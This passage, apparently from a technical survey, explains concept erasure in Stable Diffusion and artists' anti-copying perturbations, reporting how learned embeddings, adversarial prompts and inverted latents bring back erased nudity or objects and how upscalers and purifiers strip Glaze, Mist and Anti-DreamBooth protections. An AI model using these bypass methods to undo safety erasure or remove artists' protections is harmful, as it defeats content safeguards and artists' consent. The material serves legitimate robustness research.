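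### Measuring whether the pictures are still any good

A defence can lower ASR by making the generator less useful. A generator that returned a grey square for every prompt would have an ASR of zero. *TEA* notes that several methods for removing celebrities did well partly because the generator stopped drawing faces at all. Papers therefore also report other measures, usually on images generated from harmless captions.

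CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts. It is the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings, averaged over many images and often multiplied by 100. In *TEA*'s tests on 5,000 captions, unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 31.45, and the defended versions scored between 28.80 and 31.36. The score shares CLIP's weaknesses, including its tendency to treat words in an image as a description of the object.

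FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures realism by comparing a set of generated images with a set of reference images. A pretrained network turns every image into a list of features. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the features in each set,

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, but FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. A generator that drew convincing dogs for every cat prompt and convincing cats for every dog prompt would not be penalised. FID also depends on the test set-up. UCE has an FID of 11.75 in *TEA* and 33.67 in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which used twice as many captions and erased more kinds of content.

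LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) also uses a network's internal features, but it measures how different two pictures look. It can miss serious damage. Across the 13 versions of erasure methods in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, FID ranged from 17.77 to 51.24, while LPIPS stayed between 0.46 and 0.50. A high value is bad if the picture should have stayed the same, but *TEA* treats it as good for pictures in the style of an artist the defence is supposed to remove. With SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, LPIPS was 0.41 for pictures in Van Gogh's style and 0.49 for those in other artists' styles, so the high value for Van Gogh was not a sign of selective removal.

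The number of queries, or how many times the attacker must call the system to succeed, measures how much effort an attack takes. If each picture has a 10% chance of success, the attacker needs ten queries on average. The number matters when an online service can limit or ban users, but it matters little if the attacker can prepare the prompt on a downloaded copy and send only the finished version. Averaging over successful attacks alone makes an attack that usually stops without succeeding look as if it needs few queries.

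### When CLIP judges CLIP

CLIP similarity can be an unreliable score for generators that contain CLIP, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses the text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14. Suppose a misspelling of "bicycle" has an embedding close to that of "motorcycle". The generator draws a motorcycle, and if the same CLIP model is used to compare this picture with the misspelt prompt, the score is high. Comparing the picture with the correctly spelt caption avoids this error, but not every error that the generator and the scoring model share.

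*Beyond Text Prompts* uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to decide whether Stable Diffusion still draws an object after an erasure method is applied to remove it. If CLIP fails to recognise an unusual picture of the object, the test counts the object as erased.

Safety filters raise the same problem. Four of the five conventional classifiers in Qu and colleagues' study use CLIP, including Stable Diffusion's own filter. If one of them is used to score an attack on a system whose filter also uses CLIP, the same CLIP error may let a harmful picture past the filter and then cause it to be counted as harmless. The attack's measured success rate is then too low where the filter is weakest. NudeNet does not use CLIP, so it is a more independent check for nudity. For other content, the safest check is to have people label a random sample that includes pictures the automated classifier labelled harmless.

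## Can a concept be removed from Stable Diffusion for good?

Stable Diffusion can draw nudity, gore and recognisable people because its training data contained such pictures. Its developers could filter the data and retrain the model, but Chen and colleagues left this option out of their main comparison because it costs too much for most purposes. Concept erasure instead changes the trained model to stop it producing a chosen object, style or kind of content.

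Erasing a concept from Stable Diffusion does not change the copies people have already downloaded. It is useful when users can access only the edited model, for example through a website, or when a company wants to keep a concept from appearing by accident. Someone who has the edited weights may be able to train the concept back in. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that did this with a few pictures. Most tests of erasure check whether the concept can return without retraining.

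### Training the model away from a concept

ESD ("erasing Stable Diffusion", 2023) trains the U-Net to move away from a concept when the prompt names it. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference. Write $\eta_0$ for the frozen copy's noise prediction, $c$ for the text embedding of the concept's name and $\mu$ for the strength of the erasure. The target for the new prediction is

$$\eta^* = \eta_0(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \mu\big(\eta_0(z_t,t,c)-\eta_0(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

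and the loss is the squared distance to it:

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\eta_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\eta^*\|_2^2\right]$$

The target is the guidance formula with a negative scale. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for one noise value with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "airplane". At $\mu=1$ the target is −0.1, as far below 0.2 as the original prediction was above it. The developer supplies only the concept's name, not pictures. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where text enters the U-Net, and ESD-u changes the other layers.

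### Editing the weights in one step

UCE (unified concept editing) has no training loop. It edits the matrices that turn text into the keys and values of cross-attention. Let $W_0$ be one of these matrices, $e$ the text vector of the concept to erase, and $a$ the vector of a harmless replacement, called the anchor. For nudity, the anchor might be the empty text. UCE looks for a new matrix $W$ that handles $e$ as the old one handled $a$ and changes little for a list $P$ of other texts:

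$$\min_W\; \|We-W_0a\|_2^2+\sum_{p\in P}\|Wp-W_0p\|_2^2$$

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. If the second term protects every direction equally, with weight $\lambda$, the solution is

$$W = W_0\left(I+\frac{(a-e)\,e^\top}{\lambda+\|e\|_2^2}\right)$$

Suppose that all text vectors have length 1 and $\lambda$ is close to 0. Then $We$ is almost equal to $W_0a$, so "airplane" has the effect of the anchor. But the output for every other text vector also shifts in the same direction, in proportion to that vector's cosine with $e$. If "helicopter" has a cosine of 0.6 with "airplane", it gets 60% of the shift, while a text at right angles to "airplane" gets none. Erasure therefore tends to damage a concept's close neighbours first, unless they are on the protected list.

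Edits of this kind are very fast. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists an erasure time of 3 seconds for RECE, which repeats such edits, and 75 minutes for ESD.

### Erasure trained against adversarial prompts

Receler (2024) applies the idea of adversarial training to erasure. It adds small trainable layers to the U-Net and, in outline, alternates between two steps:

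1. Search for a text embedding $c'$ that brings the concept back, by minimising $\|\eta_\theta(z_t,t,c')-\eta_0(z_t,t,c)\|_2^2$.
2. Train the added layers so that $c'$, too, leads away from the concept.

The search can use gradients because it runs over embeddings, which are continuous. As with adversarial training for CLIP, the result depends on how well the search covers later attacks. An attacker who has the model files can also remove the added layers, which restores the original model.

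### Correcting the picture during generation

Some methods leave the weights alone and change the denoising steps. The simplest is a negative prompt, which steers each step away from an unwanted text. Cai and colleagues use a more elaborate version. With $p$ for an embedding that represents the unwanted concept and $\beta$ for the strength of the correction, the prediction becomes

$$\tilde\eta = \eta(\varnothing)+g\big(\eta(c)-\eta(\varnothing)\big)-\beta\big(\eta(p)-\eta(\varnothing)\big)$$

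where $c$ is now the user's prompt, and the latent and step number are left out for brevity.

One embedding cannot cover a broad concept such as violence, which includes blood, gunfights and riots. Cai and colleagues therefore wrote 400 prompts per concept and a matching version of each without the concept. They generated four pictures from every prompt, took the differences between the pictures' CLIP embeddings, and grouped these into 16 clusters. They then found a text embedding to match each cluster's centre. During generation, the method subtracts the text embedding closest to the user's prompt, or none if none is close enough. On a set of prompts that often lead to unsafe pictures, the share of pictures that the Q16 classifier flagged fell from 35.6% to 5.2%.

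Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Corrector*, check the emerging picture instead of the prompt. Long before denoising ends, the current latent and the predicted noise give an estimate of the final latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\tilde\eta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The decoder turns this estimate into a rough picture, and a vision-language model checks it for the unwanted concept. If the model finds the concept, the remaining steps use a substitute text, such as a description of a fully clothed person. The substitute applies only to the parts of the picture linked to the concept if the check comes early, and to the whole picture if it comes late.

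The timing of the check matters. In tests with 50 steps, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced nudity 61.5% of the time on the test prompts without a check, and a single check with 40 steps left reduced the rate to about 12%. A check at the very start hardly helped because the picture was still noise, and a check with 10 steps left came too late and reduced the rate only to about 53%. Two checks, with 40 and 20 steps left, reduced the rate to 4.0%.

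Chen and colleagues point out that users can bypass such methods with simple code changes. These methods therefore suit a hosted service much better than a model that people download.

### Why a concept can survive erasure

For Stable Diffusion to generate an airplane from a prompt, the text has to steer the denoising towards airplanes, and the U-Net has to be able to denoise an airplane well. Damaging the steering is enough to make the word "airplane" fail, but it may leave the U-Net's ability to denoise airplanes almost intact. Other inputs can then still produce an airplane, such as an unusual wording, an embedding that no ordinary word produces, or a latent that already contains an airplane's outline.

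The solution for UCE shows this in miniature. Let $e=(1,0)$ and $a=(0.6,0.8)$, with $\lambda=0$. In the edited model, $e$ now produces the keys and values of the anchor. But the vector $q=(1.67,-1.33)$ produces

$$Wq = W_0\big(q+1.67\,(a-e)\big) = W_0\,(1,0) = W_0e$$

apart from rounding, which is exactly what the erased word used to produce. The bracket in the solution is the same for every layer, so this one vector restores the concept in all of them. Whether any input to the text encoder gives that vector is another matter, but an attacker with the weights can search for one that comes close.

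### What happens with text, embeddings and latents

Weng and colleagues tested how often such inputs bring concepts back. They erased ten everyday object classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler. For each class they generated 150 pictures from five short templates and 30 random starts. They used an object detector to measure the concept reproduction rate, the share of pictures in which the erased object appears. The rate for the unedited model was 96.1%.

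Besides plain prompts, they used adversarial prompts from an automated attack called Ring-A-Bell. They also tried two inputs that are common in image editing and personalisation. One is a learned embedding, made by textual inversion. This method keeps the U-Net fixed and searches for a new "word" $v$ that helps it to denoise a given reference picture:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\left[\|\eta-\eta_\theta(z_t,t,[c,v])\|_2^2\right]$$

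where $[c,v]$ is the prompt with the new word inserted. The other input is an inverted latent, made by running the denoising steps backwards from a picture to the noise that would generate it. A white-box attacker prepares these inputs on the erased model, and a black-box attacker prepares them on ordinary Stable Diffusion.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
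| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, black-box, from noisy reference pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Inverted latent, white-box, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent, black-box, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent, black-box, prompt naming the object | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

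Adversarial prompts undo much of the erasure achieved by ESD and UCE, but they don't change Receler's average result across the ten classes. However, the model from which Receler was meant to erase cars still produced them in 78.9% of pictures under adversarial prompts, compared with an average of 7.7% for the other nine classes. Even with plain prompts, it produced cars in half of the pictures.

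Learned embeddings are the clearest evidence that ESD and UCE hide objects instead of removing them. Textual inversion learns an embedding for one new word and leaves the U-Net's weights fixed, so it cannot teach the network to draw an airplane. Access to the erased model helps the attack a lot but isn't essential. Adding faint random noise to the reference pictures raised the black-box success rate against ESD from 41.2% to 74.0%. Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to a drift in the embedding's meaning.

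The results for inverted latents look the worst but are harder to interpret. Running a denoiser backwards and then forwards roughly retraces the same path, and this could work even for objects the model could not draw unaided. The white-box rates of over 90% show that an erased model can return a picture the attacker already has. That matters for an image editor, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can generate by itself. The black-box rows are more informative about the edits. UCE's rate with an empty prompt is almost the same as the unedited model's, as expected from a method that changes only how text is handled.

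Weng and colleagues also propose a repair called IRECE. At one chosen step, it uses cross-attention to find the region of the latent linked to the erased concept and replaces that region with fresh noise. In the white-box test with an empty prompt, the rate fell to 35.1% for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.4% for UCE. The repair runs outside the model's weights, so an attacker with white-box access could leave it out.

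Receler's resistance to adversarial prompts also depends on the test. Meng and colleagues used it to erase birds from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and still found birds in 59.5% of pictures from ordinary prompts and 78% from adversarial ones. Weng and colleagues reported 2.7% and 4.0% for birds. Their plain templates always named the concept, whereas Meng and colleagues had a language model write 100 varied prompts. Meng and colleagues argue that Receler relies on the concept's name being in the prompt. The two studies also used different base models and detectors, so the cause is uncertain, but a rate near 15% is clearly not a general property of Receler.

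### Lower likelihood or disrupted guidance?

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, propose two accounts of what erasure does. In "guidance-based avoidance", the text no longer steers the model to the concept, but the model could still draw it. In "destruction-based removal", the text still steers towards the concept, but pictures of it have become unlikely, and the model ends up at something nearby. Bayes' rule gives a compact way to put the difference:

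$$p(z\mid c)\;\propto\;p(z)\;p(c\mid z)$$

Avoidance changes the second factor, which links pictures to text. Destruction lowers the first, which measures how likely the picture is without any text.

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and tried to recover each in several ways. They used textual inversion and an adversarial prompt attack. They also had the original model carry out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model complete the rest. In another test, they added extra noise after every step so that the denoising could stray further from its usual path. They also masked part of a picture and had the edited model fill in the gap.

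Three of the methods try to remove the concept more aggressively. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at denoising pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model against them. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still draw.

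| Method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
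| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

With plain prompts, all seven methods appear to remove the concept, and the differences between them are tiny. With a learned embedding, recovery rates range from 0.6% to 71.2%. The methods that best resist recovery also do the most damage to unrelated concepts, and the two rankings are almost identical. The model edited with gradient ascent still draws about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably, so general damage doesn't fully explain its low recovery rates.

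Lu and colleagues also examined what replaced the concept as they strengthened the erasure. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent substitute, which fits their account of destruction. The two versions of ESD produced varied images, closer to what the model generates without a prompt.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the division into two groups is imperfect. Models edited with STEREO resist learned embeddings about as well as those edited with the task-vector method, but they are much more likely to finish a picture that the original model started. A model edited with the task-vector method could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* by Van Gogh. In some cases, extra noise recovered a concept that both optimised attacks had missed, even from models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO. The failure of a single attack therefore does not prove that a concept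 is gone.

The results of two of these tests need careful interpretation. In the extra-noise test, Lu and colleagues ran the model several times and kept the picture with the best CLIP score, so repeated sampling raises those rates. In the masked-picture test, they gave the classifier the whole image, including the part they had supplied, and it recognised the concept 62% to 69% of the time for every method. Similarity within the masked area distinguishes the methods better, and STEREO scored lowest on that measure.

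### What thorough erasure costs

Chen and colleagues compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. These include two versions of ESD and three strengths of SLD (safe latent diffusion), which steers away from unsafe content during generation. They tried to erase nudity, violence and horror together, using 14 keywords. The table shows how much seven of the methods reduced the number of unsafe pictures, first on four collections of prompts and then on adversarial prompts. FID was calculated on pictures generated from harmless captions, and lower is better.

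| Method | Reduction, ordinary collections | Reduction, adversarial prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 5.44% | 24.35% | 17.77 |
| ESD-x | 7.88% | 14.57% | 18.64 |
| UCE | 26.09% | 45.57% | 33.67 |
| MACE | 33.51% | 84.99% | 51.24 |
| SLD, medium | 58.43% | 32.01% | 24.02 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.58% | 93.96% | 22.24 |
| SLD, maximum | 91.81% | 96.09% | 33.43 |

The two reductions are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues erased each theme separately for the adversarial test. Several methods performed much better on that narrower task.

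ESD barely worked on the broad task. On the 4chan prompts, both versions of ESD produced slightly more unsafe pictures than the original model. Chen and colleagues suspect that ESD needs different settings for each concept. Horror was especially difficult for methods that change the weights, probably because it depends more on mood than on any particular object. So results on everyday objects are a poor guide to how well a method will remove unsafe content.

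AdvUnlearn, which adversarially trains the text encoder, was the most robust of the methods that change the weights. Its FID was better than UCE's, but its pictures matched their captions less well than medium SLD's, with a CLIP score of 23.20 against 25.47. MACE, which learns to suppress the regions of unsafe pictures that show the concept, was nearly as robust, but its pictures matched their captions far less well. Its CLIP score was 16.39, so many of its pictures of harmless scenes evidently had little to do with the caption.

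Erasure can also reduce harmless, related content more than the concept it targets. Chen and colleagues compared how much each method reduced exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals with how much it reduced feet, armpits and bellies. SalUn, which trains on unsafe pictures, reduced the harmless body parts by 6.4 percentage points more. They conclude that the method treats the whole human body as nudity.

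Averages over everyday captions can hide damage to close neighbours. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, therefore tested whether a model that had lost Barack Obama could still draw other celebrities, such as Will Smith. Their method, PPAA, edits the same matrices as UCE but limits how far the concept moves. With margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, its two main losses are

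$$\max\big(\cos(We,W_0e)-m_1,\,0\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\max\left(m_2-\frac{\cos(We,W_0a)}{\cos(W_0e,W_0a)},\,0\right)$$

The first pushes the concept away from its old position and stops once it is far enough. The second makes the concept keep at least a fraction $m_2$ of its original similarity to the anchor, so that erasing one politician does not erase what the model has learned about people in general. Chatthee and colleagues set $m_2$ to 0.4.

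One study erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked the edited model with learned embeddings. It measured the side effects of the erasure with CMMD, a distance between the images that the edited and original models generate from harmless captions.

| Method | Attack success rate | CMMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 79% | 4.05 |
| ESD | 69% | 13.94 |
| PPAA | 20% | 1.43 |
| STEREO | 4% | 139.47 |
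| DUO | 1% | 6.44 |

STEREO fits the pattern Lu and colleagues found, resisting attacks strongly and severely damaging the model. But DUO, which trains on preferences between pictures, resisted attacks better than STEREO and did less damage than ESD. PPAA beat both UCE and ESD on each measure. With current methods, more thorough erasure therefore tends to cause more side effects, but it does not always do so.

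Neither result amounts to permanent removal. A different attack, which optimises the prompt, succeeded 92% of the time against both UCE and ESD, 83% against PPAA, 47% against DUO and only 8% against STEREO.

### Do the results carry over to newer models?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. SDXL keeps the U-Net and cross-attention, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX use transformers instead, so methods that edit particular layers have to be adapted for these models. Methods that make corrections during generation transfer more easily because they need little more than the model's noise predictions or their equivalent.

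Cai and colleagues tested their correction on two newer models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with three sets of adversarial prompts. The attack success rate fell from 34–71% to 13–24% on SDXL and from 60–72% to 8–31% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. SAFREE, an earlier method that filters the prompt's embedding, also helped on both models, though usually less. Meng and colleagues report that Concept Corrector reduced the share of SDXL pictures containing nudity from 29% to 2.5%. These results are encouraging for a hosted service, but the prompt sets were not designed to defeat these corrections, so an adaptive attack might do considerably better.

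Early results from editing the weights are less convincing. Chatthee and colleagues ran a preliminary comparison on FLUX with three concepts: Barack Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse.

| Method on FLUX | Concept still recognised | CMMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 33% | 268.42 |
| ESD | 0% | 1,511.69 |
| PPAA | 1% | 239.61 |

UCE failed to erase Mickey Mouse, which agrees with the earlier result from *ScaleErasure*, where UCE left the number of explicit detections slightly higher on another newer type of generator. ESD removed all three concepts but also noticeably changed Donald Duck, so the conflict between removing a concept and sparing its neighbours appears on FLUX as well. The recognition rates are for prompts that simply name the concept. UCE and ESD had also largely passed this test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 before learned embeddings brought the concepts back.

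## Can altered images stop a diffusion model from copying or editing them?

Illustrators who post pictures online may want to stop strangers from training Stable Diffusion to imitate their style. Several free tools are meant to prevent this by changing the pictures slightly before publication. These changes are adversarial perturbations, but the usual roles are reversed because the artist adds them and the person who trains or runs the diffusion model tries to undo them. Papers disagree about who the attacker is. The developers of Glaze, the best-known tool, call the imitation an attack, while the developers of Mist, a similar tool, call their own method an attack. For clarity, this section calls the person who adds the perturbation the protector and the person who wants to use the picture anyway the copier.

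Copying an artist's style usually involves fine-tuning. The copier collects some of the artist's pictures, adds a made-up name to each caption and trains the model a little further on them. The copier can then request the style by including that name in a prompt. A prompt alone is enough to copy Van Gogh's style, but not that of an artist who hardly appears in the training data. Editing a photograph needs no fine-tuning, because the user can pass it through the autoencoder and have the model redraw it.

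### Attacking the encoder or the denoiser

Both kinds of copying begin with the autoencoder's encoder, $\mathcal{E}$, which compresses the picture into a latent. A protector can move that latent towards a chosen target $z^*$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z^*\|_2^2$$

A 512 by 512 picture has 48 pixel values for every number in its latent, so faint changes to many pixels can add up to a large shift in the latent, as they do in CLIP.

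Glaze is a protection of this kind. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, describe how it chooses the target. It ranks 50 styles by their distance from the artist's own, as measured by CLIP, and picks one at random from the third quarter of the list. An image generator redraws the artwork in that style, and the latent of the redrawn version becomes $z^*$. A painting by Edvard Munch might get a target in the style of Van Gogh, so that a model trained on the altered Munch learns the wrong style. Instead of a per-pixel limit, Glaze adds a penalty when the visible change, measured by LPIPS, exceeds a threshold $p$:

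$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z^*\|_2^2+\alpha\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,x)-p,\,0\big)$$

Mist's encoder mode uses the latent of one unrelated picture as the target for every artwork and finds the perturbation with PGD. Salman and colleagues introduced PhotoGuard in 2023 to protect photographs from editing. Its simple version also attacks the encoder, with a target such as a plain grey image. The other version needs more compute because it calculates gradients through the editing process itself. It optimises the perturbation to make the finished edit match a chosen picture.

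The other main objective is to raise the denoising loss, so that the U-Net predicts the noise badly for this picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\left[\|\eta-\eta_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|_2^2\right]$$

This is Stable Diffusion's training loss, with $z_t$ now made from the altered picture's latent, $\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)$. The protector raises it by changing the picture. The difficulty is that the copier's fine-tuning lowers the same loss through the weights, and may cancel the effect. Anti-DreamBooth, a tool for protecting photographs of people, therefore tries to predict the fine-tuned weights. With $L$ for the denoising loss, its problem is roughly

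$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta^*,x+\delta)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta,x+\delta)$$

It alternates between a few steps of simulated fine-tuning and a few steps of updating the perturbation. Mist has a mode that attacks the denoiser too, but Hönig and colleagues could not reproduce effective protection with it and tested only the encoder mode.

The encoder is the more consistent target because fine-tuning normally leaves it unchanged. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 also use the same encoder, so a perturbation made for one version affects the other, but it may have little effect on a model with a different autoencoder.

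### Why the protector is at a disadvantage

The protector has to choose the perturbation before the copier chooses a method. Write $S(m,x')$ for how well the copier succeeds with method $m$ on the published picture $x'$, and $M$ for the set of methods available. The copier can achieve

$$\max_{m\in M}\ S(m,\,x+\delta)$$

Once the picture is published, $\delta$ is fixed, but $M$ grows whenever someone releases a new tool, so this maximum can rise but not fall. Replacing the picture with a better-protected version doesn't help if the person copying it, or an internet archive, has kept the old one.

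Purification is much harder to defeat when it is used to remove an image's protection than when it is used to defend a classifier. DiffPure lost much of its measured robustness as a classifier defence once attackers optimised their images against it. An artist could likewise optimise a protected image against a known purifier, but the copier may use one that didn't exist when the image was published.

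The copier can also look at the results, try something else and keep the best one. The artist can't see these attempts, and the tools offer no way to check how vulnerable a particular style is.

### What human raters preferred

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. They protected 18 pictures per artist and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them, either directly or with one of four countermeasures built from existing techniques. They assumed the copier had no unprotected pictures, which favours the protector.

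For each of ten prompts, five paid online raters compared a picture from this model with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. They judged which picture had the higher quality and which better matched the artist's style. The success rate is the share of votes for the picture from the model trained on protected art. It would be about 50% if protection had no effect and close to 0% if protection worked perfectly.

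| Protection | No countermeasure: quality / style | Best single countermeasure: quality / style | Best of four: quality / style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% / 21.8% | 45.0% / 44.0% | 56.6% / 52.4% |
| Glaze | 22.2% / 30.8% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 56.6% / 51.2% |
| Mist | 9.0% / 19.4% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |

All three tools clearly hinder someone who tries to copy a style without countermeasures. The best single countermeasure, which uses a public image upscaler, removes most of that protection. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so its success doesn't depend on whether the model could already reproduce the style.

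Hönig and colleagues describe their best results as indistinguishable, on average, from copies of unprotected art. This is a slight overstatement for any single countermeasure, since all six figures are below 50% and Glaze's quality figure is more than ten points below. The last column is above 50%, but it compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt on unprotected art. If all five pictures were equally good on average and raters ranked them consistently, the best of the four would win 80% of the time. The protections may therefore still have had some effect, but this helps artists little, because a real copier can also make several attempts.

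Careless raters are a particular problem in this design because random answers give a success rate of 50%, which looks like a complete failure of protection. After a pilot study produced answers barely better than chance, Hönig and colleagues added quality checks. The low figures in the first column show that the final raters could tell good copies from bad ones. Few of the raters were probably artists. Most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in these tools. Hönig and colleagues reply that buyers of digital art are often not artists either.

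Averages also hide large differences between artists. With Glaze and the upscaling method, the success rate for quality was 12% for one contemporary artist and 54% for another. The model imitated the better-protected artist's style poorly even from unprotected pictures, so Glaze may have added little protection.

### Removal tools since 2024

Protection tools are public, so anyone can run one on ordinary pictures and obtain pairs that differ only in the perturbation. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on such examples to detect and reconstruct a perturbation, then subtracted the reconstruction from the picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) infers from LightShed's success that existing protections use a fairly small and regular family of patterns.

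LightShed recognised 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade, a tool that poisons training data, and flagged no clean pictures. Foerster and colleagues also report that it works against Glaze. The danger to artists is that a company could remove the protection from their pictures. Detection alone does not necessarily harm them, because a company that discards every protected picture is doing what they wanted. In a University of Cambridge article, Foerster said that artists "are still at risk" and called for better tools.

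LightShed did poorly in a later comparison with general models that redraw a picture according to a text instruction (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026, *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*). The researchers protected photographs of cats with Mist, applied each removal method and used textual inversion to teach a diffusion model the "concept" in the results. Raters then compared the pictures the model generated. They preferred pictures based on unprotected photographs to those based on LightShed's output in over 85% of pairs. When judging how well the pictures showed a cat, they preferred those based on output from OpenAI's GPT-4o to those based on unprotected photographs in over 80% of pairs.

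Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist. But their raters' judgements did not differ significantly between pictures generated after training on unprotected photographs and those generated after training on Mist-protected photographs with no removal. There may have been little protection to remove, in which case LightShed itself did much of the damage. The comparison was small, with 15 raters and roughly 20 pairs per condition. GPT-4o's preference rate shows that it can produce a convincing cat, which is easier than preserving an unfamiliar artist's style.

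Pleimling and colleagues also ran a test on art, using 19 Mist-protected paintings by Van Gogh. When a diffusion model was fine-tuned directly on these paintings, a CLIP model ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for 1.3% of the generated pictures. When FLUX redrew the paintings before fine-tuning, this rose to 74.6%, compared with 48.2% for INSIGHT, an earlier method designed to remove such protection. However, CLIP ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1%. The paper gives no figure for unprotected paintings, so it is unclear how close 74.6% comes to full recovery.

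*Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a purifier called UDAP. It uses the inversion described earlier, in which the denoiser runs backwards from a picture towards noise and then forwards again. An ordinary picture comes back almost unchanged, with an average error of 0.004 on the paper's scale. The error was 0.034 for pictures altered with Anti-DreamBooth, 0.056 for Mist and 0.669 for PID, which attacks only the encoder. UDAP adjusts the picture's latent to reduce this error.

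Zheng and colleagues tested it on photographs of faces, four per person, using DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that teaches a model one particular subject. The table shows how closely the generated faces matched the right person, as measured by a face-recognition model. A higher score means more successful copying, and unprotected photographs scored 0.63.

| Protection | No purification | DiffPure | UDAP |
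|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Mist | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| MetaCloak | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

UDAP removes nearly all of the measured effect of Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Anti-Diffusion and MetaCloak, both designed to survive purification, keep a little more of theirs. Pictures generated from purified MetaCloak photographs were still much less realistic than those generated from unprotected photographs, with an FID of 265 compared with 142. UDAP worked equally well when the protector and the purifier used different versions of Stable Diffusion, so hiding which version the protection targets would not help.

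These results come from automatic measures of faces, with no human raters, and do not cover Glaze or PhotoGuard. None of the protections was designed to counter UDAP. Zheng and colleagues offer a proof that every effective perturbation must cause a large inversion error. The proof assumes that the inversion runs almost all the way to noise, whereas UDAP stops halfway. It also makes a strong assumption about how smoothly the denoiser behaves near pure noise. A future protection might therefore be effective with a smaller inversion error.

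Pleimling and colleagues did test protections designed with knowledge of the removal method, including a version of UnGANable, which protects faces from editing by an older type of image generator. They took 17 pictures whose original protection they had already defeated and searched for new perturbations, running their redrawing model after every step of the search. Only about three of the new versions survived. The search stopped making progress after four steps, so a better search might produce stronger protection. Of these tests, this one comes closest to photo editing, but it did not involve diffusion-based editing or PhotoGuard. How well PhotoGuard would hold up against the newer removal tools is still unknown.

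### Why one ruined copy proves little

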